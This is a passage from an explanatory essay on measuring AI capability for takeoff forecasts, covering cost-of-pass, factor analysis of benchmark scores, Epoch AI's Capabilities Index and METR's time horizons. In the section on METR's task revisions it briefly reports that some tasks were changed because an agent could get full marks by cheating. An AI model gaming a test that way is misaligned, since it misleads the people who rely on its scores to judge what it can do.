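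*Cost-of-Pass* suggests a simpler monetary measure, the expected cost of getting one correct answer. This is the cost of an attempt divided by the chance of success. If an attempt costs $1 and succeeds a quarter of the time, the cost-of-pass is $4. If a model never succeeds, the cost is infinite, and the cheapest option is to hire a human expert. The measure combines accuracy and running cost in one unit with a true zero.

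*Cost-of-Pass* found that small models were the most cost-effective for basic arithmetic and similar tasks, large models for tasks that need a lot of knowledge, and reasoning models for complex quantitative problems. The ranking of models therefore depends on the kind of task, and anyone combining these results into one number has to decide how much each kind matters.

Willingness to pay might supply the weights. A modeller could estimate the most an AI laboratory would pay for a system, or how much more it would pay for better judgement than for better coding, much as Trajtenberg did for scanner features. The laboratory is the right customer to study for a takeoff model because it would be paying for help with research.

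But willingness to pay can also change when the AI system doesn't. Suppose a day of research labour costs $1,000 and a laboratory would pay up to $10,000 a day for an AI system that does the work of ten researchers. If AI makes research labour so abundant that the daily wage falls to $200, the laboratory will pay at most $2,000 a day for the same system, since it could hire ten people for that amount. The system does as much research as before, but its monetary value has fallen by 80%. This could easily happen during a takeoff, when A is supposed to be rising fastest.

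Dividing by the wage solves the problem in this example, because the system is worth ten researchers both times. But this works only for research that people could also do. If no number of hired researchers could produce an idea, there is no wage to divide by. The most a laboratory would pay then depends on the profit it expects from the idea and on how much money its investors have given it.

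## The general factor in benchmark scores

How skills are weighted matters less when they improve together. If the model that writes the best code also reasons best and knows the most, every sensible set of weights will rank it first. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

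If scores roughly follow a bell curve, two benchmarks with a correlation of 0.73 rank nearly one in four pairs of models in opposite orders. Factor analysis, which psychologists developed for human intelligence tests, estimates how much of the variation in scores a single number could account for.

### From correlations to a factor

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look unrelated. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, put the average correlation between human tests at about 0.45 to 0.50. Spearman proposed that every score depends on one general ability, g, and on something specific to the test:

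score on test i = a_i · g + specific part

Researchers first rescale g and each test to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The loading, a_i, is then the correlation between test i and g. If the specific parts are unrelated, two tests correlate only because both depend on g, and their correlation is the product of their loadings. Invented loadings of 0.9 for coding, 0.8 for maths, 0.7 for science and 0.6 for images give this table:

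| | Coding | Maths | Science | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 1 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Maths | 0.72 | 1 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Science | 0.63 | 0.56 | 1 | 0.42 |
| Images | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 1 |

Factor analysis infers the loadings from the correlations. Here the square of the coding loading is 0.72 × 0.63 / 0.56 = 0.81, so the loading is 0.9. If a single factor is enough, the products 0.72 × 0.42, 0.63 × 0.48 and 0.54 × 0.56 must be equal, as they are here. When such products differ by more than chance would explain, explaining the correlations requires a second factor.

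A squared loading is the share of a test's variance that comes from g. The four squares average 0.575, so g accounts for 57.5% of the total variance. It also accounts for all of the common variance, the part the tests share.

Principal component analysis uses the same table but finds the weighted sum of scores that captures as much of the total variance as possible, without separating common from specific variance. In this example the first component captures 67%, more than g does, because the specific parts of the scores also enter the sum. Percentages from different studies are therefore hard to compare. A large first component also indicates little more than a high average correlation. If twelve tests all correlate at 0.79, the first component always captures 81% of the variance.

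### One large factor in AI scores

Researchers apply these methods to AI by treating models as the test-takers. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 open models from a public leaderboard and removed near-copies until 591 were left. They expected separate factors for reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialist knowledge, as in theories of human intelligence. Kearns (2025) recounts in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that this structure did not fit the data, but a general factor and a smaller factor combining reading and knowledge did.

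Later studies found an even larger first factor. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used 96 model configurations from the same leaderboard, counting each reasoning setting of a model separately. *AGC-Bench* (2026) instead tested creativity in six domains.

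| Study | Test takers | Tests | Share of total variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human studies | people | varies | 40–50% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 models | 12 | 66% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 models | 10 | 75% |
| Zhu | 96 configurations | 12 | 79% |
| *AGC-Bench* | 83 models | 6 | 81.5% |

These factors may not be the same quantity. The creativity factor in *AGC-Bench* remained after the researchers controlled for scores on a reasoning test. A general factor summarizes whichever tests researchers include, and a test of something unusual may be almost unrelated to it. Haznitrama and colleagues gave models Raven's matrices, a visual puzzle test from human psychology. Scores on the image version correlated at only 0.09 with the models' average on standard benchmarks, although the comparison covered at most ten models.

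The number of factors depends on the rule for counting them. The studies by Zhu and by Haznitrama and colleagues each kept one factor. Both used parallel analysis, which keeps a factor only if it is larger than factors found in random data of the same shape. Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, kept eight factors from 60 models and 44 tasks. They used a looser rule, which accepts any factor that explains more variance than one average test, and aimed to explain 85% of the variance.

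### Why two tests of the same data disagreed

Zhu wanted to know whether benchmarks that imitate paid work measure anything beyond general test-taking. Four of the twelve benchmarks did this, including GDPval, a set of professional tasks. Zhu set the hypotheses and pass marks before looking at the data.

Two of Zhu's predictions about structure held. The first factor carried 74.5% of the common variance, above the required 50%, and models' scores on it tracked their release dates. Zhu also predicted that adjusting for release date would cut the factor's share by at least 15 percentage points. It fell by 14.9 points, so the prediction failed, though the uncertainty interval ran from a rise of 5 points to a fall of 33. When Zhu counted each underlying model once instead of once per setting, the fall was 24.1 points. The prediction that the economic benchmarks would form their own factor under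 parallel analysis failed more clearly.

Zhu then hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. A simple average of the eleven explained 77% of the variation. Three factors explained 81%, a small gain but larger than chance would produce. The three factors also predicted most of the non-economic benchmarks better than the average did.

The two results are compatible because extra factors can measurably improve a prediction while explaining far less variance than parallel analysis requires. With 96 configurations, a second factor had to explain as much variance as 1.57 benchmarks, and the one in the data explained only as much as 0.91. So the scores contain some information that a single number leaves out, but it isn't specific to economic tasks. Even this conclusion depends on the prediction method, because the advantage of three factors reversed when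 Zhu used decision trees, which predicted the economic scores less accurately overall.

### Release date and model size

Psychologists usually compare people of similar age. In a sample that mixed small children with adults, vocabulary would correlate with shoe size. AI samples similarly mix models from different years, and later models are better at almost everything.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, measured the effect of release date using 19 models and five benchmarks. Release date accounted for 47% of the variance in scores on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, and 72% on GPQA Diamond, a science test. If those two tests had nothing in common except the date, their scores would still correlate at √(0.47 × 0.72) = 0.58. Removing the time trend from all five benchmarks reduced the first component's share of the variance from 90% to 77%. Most of the general factor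 therefore remains among models of the same date. The removed trend also includes real progress, which takeoff models are meant to forecast.

Krakauer argues that the general factor has weakened. The first component explained 92% of the variance among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 77% among seven released in the following six months. It explained 64% among four models released after that, but these took a slightly different set of tests and were too few for any statistical check. Krakauer attributes the decline to developers specialising, for instance in reasoning models, but parallel analysis did not confirm a second factor in any period.

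The decline could also come from models becoming more alike in overall ability. Suppose general ability has a variance of 4 across a group of models, and the part of each score specific to that test has a variance of 1. Any two tests then correlate at 4/5 = 0.8. If the spread in general ability is halved, its variance falls to 1 and the correlation falls to 1/2 = 0.5, even though the tests and the effect of ability on scores are the same. Krakauer's first period lasted about twice as long as the second, so the models in it may well have differed more in ability.

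A model's size has an effect similar to that of its release date. Kearns studied 4,395 open models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning and language problems. Ordinary factor analysis produced one factor that accounted for 72% of the common variance, and models with more parameters scored higher on it. When Kearns subtracted the score predicted from each model's size, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, which is about the level found in humans.

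Kearns then built a model with size as a separate input. In this model, size influences several hidden capabilities, which determine the benchmark scores with some error. Scores follow an S-shaped curve, levelling off near 100% and near the success rate of random guessing. Two large factors, with 41% and 36% of the common variance, replaced the dominant one. A third, with 14%, resembled a smaller factor from the ordinary analysis. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor had largely been a proxy for size.

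But Kearns's other results suggest that the S-curve caused the split. A version with the curve but without size gave almost the same shares, 41%, 37% and 14%. The three factors also still rose with model size. In a test on hidden tasks, the full model had a smaller average error than principal components, 1.16 against 1.47, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The fall in the correlations is better evidence that size inflates the general factor.

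If skills have risen together partly because developers kept training larger models, they may rise less evenly in a takeoff on a fixed stock of chips, where progress has to come from better methods.

In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analyzed the answers of more than 4,000 open models to individual questions from six benchmarks. They compared six possible structures and preferred one in which each answer depends on a general factor and a second factor specific to its benchmark. Larger models scored higher on the general factor but mostly not on the specific ones. The main exception was the factor specific to a test of broad knowledge.

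The general factor ranked models similarly to the leaderboard's own average, with a rank correlation of 0.86. But after Hardy and colleagues adjusted for other influences, such as who submitted the model, only one of the models in the leaderboard's top 1% was still in the top 1% on the general factor. The two rankings agree least about the best models, and takeoff forecasts depend mostly on those models.

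### One factor from many abilities

A factor that remains after every correction for date and size may still not be a single ability. In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that the pattern Spearman had found could arise without any general ability. If the mind contains thousands of small, unrelated elements and each test draws on a random sample of them, two tests will correlate because their samples overlap.

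If one test uses a fraction p of the elements and another uses a fraction q, their expected correlation is √(p·q). Suppose coding uses 81% of the elements, maths 64%, science 49% and images 36%. The correlation between coding and maths is then √(0.81 × 0.64) = 0.72, and the other five pairs also match the table above exactly. Factor analysis would again report one factor, with loadings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. More data on these correlations could not show whether they came from one ability or from thousands.

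The psychologist Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed another explanation in 2006, called mutualism. Abilities start out unrelated, but each helps the others to grow. A child who reads well learns more mathematics from books, for example. In a simple version, the final level of each skill is

x_i = K_i + m · (sum of the other skills)

where K_i is the level that skill i would reach alone and m is the strength of the help. Suppose there are four skills, m is 0.2, and the K_i are unrelated and equally variable. The final skills all correlate at 0.67, and the first principal component captures 75% of the variance.

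Both explanations seem plausible for AI. Different benchmarks may draw on many of the same small skills, such as keeping track of names or following the format of a question. Practice at coding may also help a model learn mathematics. A large first factor could result from either of these, from a single ability, or from developers working on every skill separately.

### The case for a summary

A summary can be useful even if it causes nothing. A country's average income helps to predict how many households own cars, even though the average itself doesn't act on them. Krakauer describes a similar position in psychology, that g is an index that summarizes a person's abilities but doesn't produce them. A takeoff model could likewise use a good predictor of research output even if no one knows why it works.

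Zhu's 77% is fairly strong support for this view, because an average of eleven benchmarks predicted most of the variation in a twelfth benchmark. But the result covers only test scores of existing models, so it doesn't show that the average would predict research output equally well.

Factor scores also lack a natural unit. Researchers usually express them in standard deviations of the models in the sample, so adding a hundred weak models changes the size of that unit. Krakauer instead assigned 0 to the weakest of the 19 models and 100 to the strongest. On that scale GPT-4 scored 58 and GPT-4o scored 86, but those 28 points need not represent the same gain in research ability as 28 points elsewhere on the scale.

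### Training one skill

All the correlations in these studies come from comparing finished models, so they do not show how training a model on only one skill affects its other skills.

In the mutualism example, the correlation between skills overstates how much training one skill improves the others. Suppose a developer raises the level that coding would reach alone by one point. With m at 0.2, coding ends up 1.25 points higher, because the other skills improve and help it in turn. Each of the other three rises by 0.42 points. A forecaster who used the correlation of 0.67 to predict the effect of training would expect them to rise by 0.83 points, twice the true gain. The same correlation could appear among finished models if developers had instead worked on each skill separately, but training coding alone would then do nothing for the others.

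Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two extremes, a "deep" world and a "contingent" world. In the deep world, one underlying ability determines performance on every task, so a developer can only improve everything at once. In the contingent world, skills are unrelated, but developers work on each one because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

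A principal component analysis of the data behind the ECI gave a little evidence for the contingent world. The first component captured about half of the variance, and the second was only borderline significant. Models that scored highly on the second component were good at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, but relatively weak at vision and very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, so Epoch AI nicknamed the component "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding, which apparently had not made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

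Epoch AI considers developers' heavy spending on specialised training data stronger evidence, since developers would need less of it if every skill improved together. Even that isn't decisive, because training on specialised data might improve other skills too.

Hardy and colleagues' results suggest the same thing. Models tuned to follow instructions scored much higher on the factor specific to instruction-following, but tended to score lower on the one specific to MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories. Different people built these models, so something other than the tuning may explain the differences. A cleaner test would train copies of one model on a single skill and measure all their other skills before and after. For a takeoff model, the skill to train would be AI research, because a laboratory trying to speed up the feedback loop has the most reason to focus on it.

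## The Epoch Capabilities Index

Factor analysis works best when every model has a score on every benchmark. AI models from different years have few useful benchmarks in common, because GPT-2 would score 0% on current mathematics benchmarks and current models get nearly full marks on much older ones. Ho and colleagues developed the method behind the ECI to link such benchmarks. It estimates every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty at the same time, on one scale.

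### From scores to capability

The method predicts the score of model m on benchmark b as

score(m, b) = σ(α_b · (C_m − D_b))

C_m is the model's capability and D_b is the benchmark's difficulty. The logistic curve, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), is S-shaped and turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope, α_b, controls how quickly scores rise as models improve. If all the questions are about equally hard, the slope is steep, because a model that can answer one can answer most of the others. A mixture of easy and hard questions gives a shallower slope.

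Here are the predicted scores for two invented benchmarks. A has a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.2, and B has a difficulty of 160 and a slope of 0.1.

| Capability | Score on A | Score on B |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 12% | 5% |
| 140 | 50% | 12% |
| 150 | 88% | 27% |
| 160 | 98.2% | 50% |
| 170 | 99.8% | 73% |

Going from 160 to 170 adds less than 2 percentage points on A but 23 on B, so A is nearly useless for comparing models at that level. Solving the equation for capability turns scores back into points:

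C − D = ln(score / (1 − score)) / α

On A, a rise in score from 50% to 88% corresponds to a gain of ln(0.88/0.12)/0.2, or about 10 points, where 0.88/0.12 is the odds of a correct answer. On B, the same rise takes about 20 points. Ten points multiply the odds by 7.4 on A and by 2.7 on B, so each point multiplies the odds by a constant factor on any one benchmark, but that factor varies between benchmarks.

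The method can also compare models that have never taken the same test. Suppose three tests all have a slope of 0.2. An old model scores 88% on an easy test and 12% on a medium one, so its capability is 10 points above the easy test's difficulty and 10 points below the medium test's, which makes the medium test 20 points harder. If a new model scores 88% on the medium test and 12% on a hard one, it is 20 points more capable than the old model, and the hard test is 40 points harder than the easy one.

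Nobody knows the slopes or difficulties in advance, so Ho and colleagues give every model and benchmark the same starting values, then adjust all the values together to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores. A small penalty on large values discourages extreme estimates.

Even perfect data would not determine the scale's zero or unit, so someone has to choose them. Adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty changes no prediction, because capability and difficulty affect predictions only through their difference. Doubling them all while halving every slope also changes no prediction. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. For the public index, Epoch AI instead fixes the scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, as described earlier.

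### How well one number fits

Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the 6,802 scores in a complete table. They left out models with three or fewer scores. Epoch AI ran some of the tests itself in a consistent way, but other scores came from outside sources that used different prompts and software.

The predictions accounted for an average of 71% of the variation between models on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40. These are good results for a method that describes each model by one number, but the method estimated that number from the same scores, so its predictions for new tests would probably be worse.

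Some of the errors follow a pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which tests models on more than text, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues treat this as weak evidence that developers optimize for different things. The pattern resembles the "Claudiness" that Epoch AI found with principal component analysis. Ho and colleagues write that it is "of course not the case" that one number can cleanly capture capability, but they used one to find out whether the simplest version would be informative.

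The fit also treats each benchmark as a single score, however many questions it has. If a test's designers split it into two similar halves and published them separately, its weight in the index would roughly double, even though the questions were the same. Ho and colleagues would prefer to use answers to individual questions, but they aren't available for many benchmarks.

### The index in 2026

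By mid-2026 Epoch AI was using 41 benchmarks for the index. One unit on Ho and colleagues' original scale equals about 24 points on the public scale. Ho and colleagues estimated that the frontier advanced by 0.55 units a year, or about 13 points, which is close to the later figure of 14 points a year.

Epoch AI keeps the scores of two reference models fixed but re-estimates everything else as results arrive, so a model's score can change even if nobody has retested it. According to Epoch AI's page on Alexander Barry, the statistician who leads work on the index, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in mid-September 2026. By early November its score was 169. At 14 points a year, that 3-point change equals about two and a half months of progress.

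Epoch AI also publishes separate indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model with a Math-ECI of 160 does as well on mathematics benchmarks as one would expect from a model with a general ECI of 160. These indexes can show which model is relatively good at mathematics, but not whether AI as a whole is better at mathematics than at programming, because Epoch AI scales them all to the general index.

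The leading models rank differently on these indexes. In September, GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 on the general index, 166 to 164, and set a record of 170 in mathematics. Fable 5.1 led in software engineering, 167 to 164. A takeoff model that uses the general index would rank Astra higher, although an AI laboratory that mainly needs programmers might prefer Fable.

In November 2026 Epoch AI replaced its single best estimate of each model's score with a Bayesian method, which calculates a range of plausible scores and their probabilities. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, says the advantages are better-justified uncertainty estimates and direct comparisons between models. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a 72% probability that Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% probability that it is more capable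 than Fable 5.1. The new method changed the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about 1 point on average.

The logistic curve can't fit a perfect score exactly, because its prediction stays below 100% at any finite capability. One solution, called clipping, is to replace perfect scores with slightly lower ones. On benchmark A above, clipping a perfect score to 99% puts a model 23 points above the benchmark's difficulty, and clipping it to 99.9% puts the model 35 points above. Other benchmarks would reduce this difference in a full index, but Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, reports that the choice of clipping value still matters.

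Claude Fable 5.2 set a new record of 174 when Anthropic released it on November 9. Epoch AI's trend line, fitted to scores up to June, reaches about 168 when extended to November, so Fable 5.2 was roughly five months ahead of the trend. Bogaart and colleagues mention that AI may be speeding up AI research but caution that Fable 5.2 is only one data point. The size of its lead is also uncertain. In September, Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 a score of 162.5 with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8, a range equal to almost half a year of progress. The rise in Astra's score also suggests that the old line and the new score may not be on quite the same scale.

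### What makes the steps equal

Epoch AI intends equal steps on the index to be equally "impressive", but the logistic curve in the equation determines the size of a step. Ho and colleagues chose that curve because benchmark scores generally follow a roughly S-shaped path as models improve, but many other curves are also S-shaped.

Suppose we know only the scores on benchmark A for the five models in the table above. Two alternatives to the logistic curve are 1 − exp(−e^x), which rises gradually from 0% and levels off abruptly near 100%, and exp(−e^(−x)), which rises abruptly from 0% and levels off gradually near 100%. The table shows the gain in capability between successive models under each curve, with the first gain set to 10 points.

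| Rise in score | Logistic | Gradual start, abrupt end | Abrupt start, gradual end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% to 50% | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 50% to 88% | 10 | 6.6 | 15.1 |
| 88% to 98.2% | 10 | 3.7 | 17.3 |
| 98.2% to 99.8% | 10 | 2.4 | 17.8 |

If a developer released one of these models each year, progress would be steady under the logistic curve, slowing under the second curve and accelerating under the third. All three curves fit the scores perfectly and rank the models in the same order.

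Using many benchmarks helps to measure the distances between models, provided that the benchmarks all share one curve, apart from differences in difficulty and slope. A gain that looks small near the top of one benchmark may fall in the middle of another, and the same change in capability has to explain both scores. But chess puzzles, science questions and programming tasks may not become easier in the same way as models improve. If each benchmark b has its own curve, f_b, then any increasing function g gives a new capability scale, C′ = g(C), that fits the scores equally well, because replacing every f_b(C) with f_b(g⁻¹(C′)) leaves every predicted score unchanged. The scores then determine only the order of the models, which makes the ECI an ordinal scale.

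Testing whether the benchmarks share a curve would require many models with scores across the whole range of each benchmark, and the available data are sparse and noisy. A stricter method would admit only benchmarks with the same slope. A ten-point difference would then have a clear meaning, because it would multiply the odds of a correct answer by the same factor on every test. However, the odds of doing useful research could change quite differently from the odds of answering benchmark questions.

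The choice of curve probably makes little difference to the overall picture. ECI scores have a correlation of about 0.97 with the models' ranks, so a chart of ranks looks much like a chart of scores. A comparison of two existing models therefore hardly depends on the choice of curve. But a takeoff forecast depends on how much models improve, and ranks cannot measure that, since a laboratory could raise them faster just by releasing more versions. Because the chart of ranks looks almost the same, the straight line on the ECI chart is weak evidence that progress has been steady.

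Ho and colleagues' checks also mostly test the order of models. They found that the rankings match users' experience, with GPT-5 above o3, for example. They also found that the index closely fits the logarithm of METR's time horizon, with an R² of 0.85. This comparison tests the spacing between scores, but METR also uses a logistic curve, so the two scales could share a distortion.

The choice of benchmarks can also affect the spacing. Epoch AI looks for tests that are diverse, economically valuable, widely used and unsaturated (the best models haven't yet reached the top). Saturated tests cannot separate new models, so the set of benchmarks changes as models improve. If AI progress slowed while test designers produced benchmarks that distinguished ever smaller differences, scores on each new benchmark could keep rising as quickly as before. The fit can correct for this by assigning steeper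 slopes to the new benchmarks, but only if the assumption of a shared curve is right.

### Did progress speed up in 2024?

Epoch AI holds that a change in the slope of the index shows faster or slower progress, even though the absolute slope means nothing. It extended the index back to December 2021 and found that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. It warned that estimates from before 2023 were very uncertain. It considered the result consistent with the time horizon, whose growth sped up by 40% in October 2024.

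Ho and colleagues had found a similar change, from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. They designed their test to flag a doubling of the rate, and this 1.95-fold increase fell just short. The test also falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time in simulated data with a constant rate of progress. They therefore recommend treating a positive result as a reason to investigate further, not as proof.

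Epoch AI made a stronger case in April 2026. It fitted eight kinds of trend to the early part of each data series, including a straight line, a line with a bend, an exponential and a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, and compared how well they predicted the later part. Two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, gave the best predictions for the ECI, the logarithm of the time horizon and a mathematics index. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. In *Joining Epoch AI and linkpost*, Barry calls the evidence that progress accelerated with reasoning models "pretty conclusive".

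The fourth measure, based on a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests this may be because WeirdML allows only five attempts and no external tools, a setup that recent training hasn't focused on. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models. It adds that the three measures that accelerated mostly cover mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers and developers can easily train models by trial and error. Other skills may not have sped up as much.

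The uncertainty about the curve weakens this evidence only if the acceleration was gradual, because a gradual acceleration can disappear if the scale changes. If the best score suddenly starts to rise twice as fast, any smooth rescaling of the score also starts to rise twice as fast at that moment. The data don't clearly show which kind of acceleration occurred, since several gradually accelerating trends predicted each measure nearly as well as the two lines.

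A change in the tests could also produce a sudden bend in the index. Many new benchmarks appeared from 2024 onwards, and they concentrated on mathematics, programming and multi-step problems, where reasoning models do best. Suppose that models gain 5 points a year in factual knowledge and 15 in reasoning. An index that weights the two skills equally rises by 10 points a year. If new tests raise the weight of reasoning to 90%, the index rises by 14 points a year, even though neither skill is improving faster.

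The estimated slopes offer some support for this explanation. Benchmarks released since 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones on average, or about twice as steep if the fit omits the penalty on large values. A shift towards reasoning should produce this pattern, because reasoning models do better on the new tests than their general ability would suggest. This spreads out the scores, and a method with only one kind of capability can fit the spread only by giving the tests steeper slopes and the new models higher scores. But slopes can also be steep because a test's questions are all about equally hard.

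The other measures aren't fully independent checks. The mathematics index combines several benchmarks, and the only one from before 2024 has a slope 30% to 40% lower than the rest. METR's task collection also combines sets of short and long tasks, which may differ in slope. WeirdML, the measure that showed no acceleration, is a single set of tasks, so a change in the mix of benchmarks can't affect it. But it has so little early data that its result could easily be due to chance.

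Progress in mathematics and programming probably accelerated, since reasoning models brought a large and visible improvement in both. The evidence that general capability started to grow almost twice as fast is much weaker. One way to get more evidence would be to test old and new models on the same set of questions, covering many skills and hard enough that no model scores close to 100%.

### Four scales instead of one

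If the index included people as well as AI models, a single score for each could not correctly predict their results on every benchmark. This problem is harder to see when the index contains only AI models. Most people solve nearly all the abstract visual puzzles in a benchmark such as ARC-AGI, but do little better than guessing on GPQA's science questions. Many AI models have the opposite strengths. Placing people above these models on the scale makes the predictions for GPQA wrong, and placing them below makes the predictions for ARC-AGI wrong.

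In August 2026 researchers therefore fitted a version of the index with four abilities. They included nine groups of people as test-takers, ranging from average adults to committees of experts. Each benchmark has a weight for every ability, a_1 to a_4, and the predicted score is

score = g + (1 − g) · σ(a_1·x_1 + a_2·x_2 + a_3·x_3 + a_4·x_4 − d)

The x's are the test-taker's four abilities, d is the benchmark's difficulty and g is the score from random guessing, such as 25% on a test with four options per question. The researchers named the abilities after the benchmarks that depend on them most.

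| Ability | Typical benchmarks | Best AI models compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2 | Above average adults, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath | Above every group |
| Agentic capabilities | SWE-Bench Pro, Remote Labor Index | About level with skilled generalists |
| Older question answering | BoolQ, OpenBookQA | Unknown, for lack of recent tests |

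How AI compares with people depends on the ability being measured. Every AI model since 2023 scores above all the human groups on the science scale, probably because these tests heavily reward broad recall. On the agentic scale, which covers long practical tasks, the trend passes a committee of experts by mid-2027. The trend for fluid intelligence reaches a single expert in spring 2027 and the top human performers in mid-2028. Progress on the agentic scale also seems to have accelerated with the latest releases, while the other trends show no sign of slowing. A forecaster with only one scale would have to give a single date for when AI matches human experts.

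The four scales predicted held-out scores much better than a single scale did. Some of that improvement presumably comes from the human groups and the puzzles, which a single scale was bound to predict badly, so the improvement doesn't show that four scales are needed to describe AI models alone.

The details are fragile because the data fill only 6% of the table of test-takers and benchmarks. At first, repeated runs of the same calculation produced different sets of abilities. The researchers got consistent sets only after adding two assumptions. The first was that more expert groups are at least as good as less expert ones at everything. The second was that each new model in a series tends to improve on the last, and improves more when more time has passed. Both seem reasonable, but the second partly builds in the upward trends that the forecasts then extend.

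Even with these assumptions, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently while fitting the scores equally well. In those runs, the best AI models are still below average adults in fluid intelligence but are about to pass every human group on the agentic scale. More tests of people would help decide between the two solutions, especially on long practical tasks, which have only a handful of human results.

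The formula also assumes that a strong ability can make up for a weak one, because it adds the four together. The researchers tried a version in which a benchmark requires all its abilities at once, but the calculation did not converge. If excellent programming can't compensate for poor judgement about which experiments to run, a model's weakest ability may limit its output in AI research, and an index that adds up its abilities could greatly overstate how much it can do.

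## METR's time horizon

Epoch AI builds the ECI from test scores alone, while METR ties its scale to the time people need for the same tasks. An hour of a programmer's work is easier to picture than ten ECI points, but it is less clear whether each extra hour, or each doubling, represents the same gain in ability.

### Timing people and scoring models

METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity and asks them to finish each task as quickly as possible. These professionals have about five years of experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. If one expert finishes in 30 minutes and another in two hours, the task counts as one hour long.

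These times have errors in both directions. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* notes that leaving out failed attempts makes tasks look shorter than they are. But the hired experts lack the background knowledge of people already working on the project, so METR thinks its times are probably too long for professionals doing similar work in their own jobs. METR compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire or freelancer.

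An AI agent, meaning a model with tools for running code, then attempts each task six times, and a program marks the results. METR fits a logistic curve to them:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50% time horizon and β controls how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h, that chance is one half. An 80% chance means odds of four to one, so METR calculates the 80% horizon as h · (1/4)^(1/β).

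According to *tdko's Shortform* (2025), posted on the forum LessWrong, GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes on METR's original tasks. These figures imply a β of about 0.81, which determines the rest of the curve.

| Length of task for a human expert | Predicted success of GPT-5 |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 86% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
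| 8 hours | 26% |

A 50% horizon of two hours means that an agent is expected to complete about half of the tasks that take people two hours. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent's success rate can also vary widely between tasks of similar length. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third and had mixed results on the rest, so something other than length must account for the difference.

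Forecasters interested in AI that works without supervision may care more about the 80% horizon, but METR has less evidence for it than the chart suggests. Because the fitted curve has only two adjustable numbers, improvement on very long tasks alone makes it flatter, which METR acknowledged in January 2026 can lower the 80% horizon. METR described the 80% figure as something of an afterthought. Horizons at higher reliability are even harder to measure. Extending GPT-5's curve gives a 99% horizon of about 29 seconds, and METR would need many more very short tasks to check that.

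### From 170 tasks to 228

The first version, from March 2025, had 170 tasks from three collections. One contained short software tasks, another (HCAST) mostly longer ones, and a third (RE-Bench) research engineering problems in machine learning.

In January 2026 METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, often because a description was confusing or an agent could get full marks by cheating. The update changed how fast the best models' horizons appeared to be growing.

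| Models released since | Doubling time, 170 tasks | Doubling time, 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 197 days |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The top row hardly changes, partly because METR reused its old estimates for the earliest models. Among later models, the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, so the revised suite measures a slightly different quantity. *METR Time Horizons* estimates from the January data that horizons are growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It predicts a return to a slower pace once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) uses a large share of developers' computing power.

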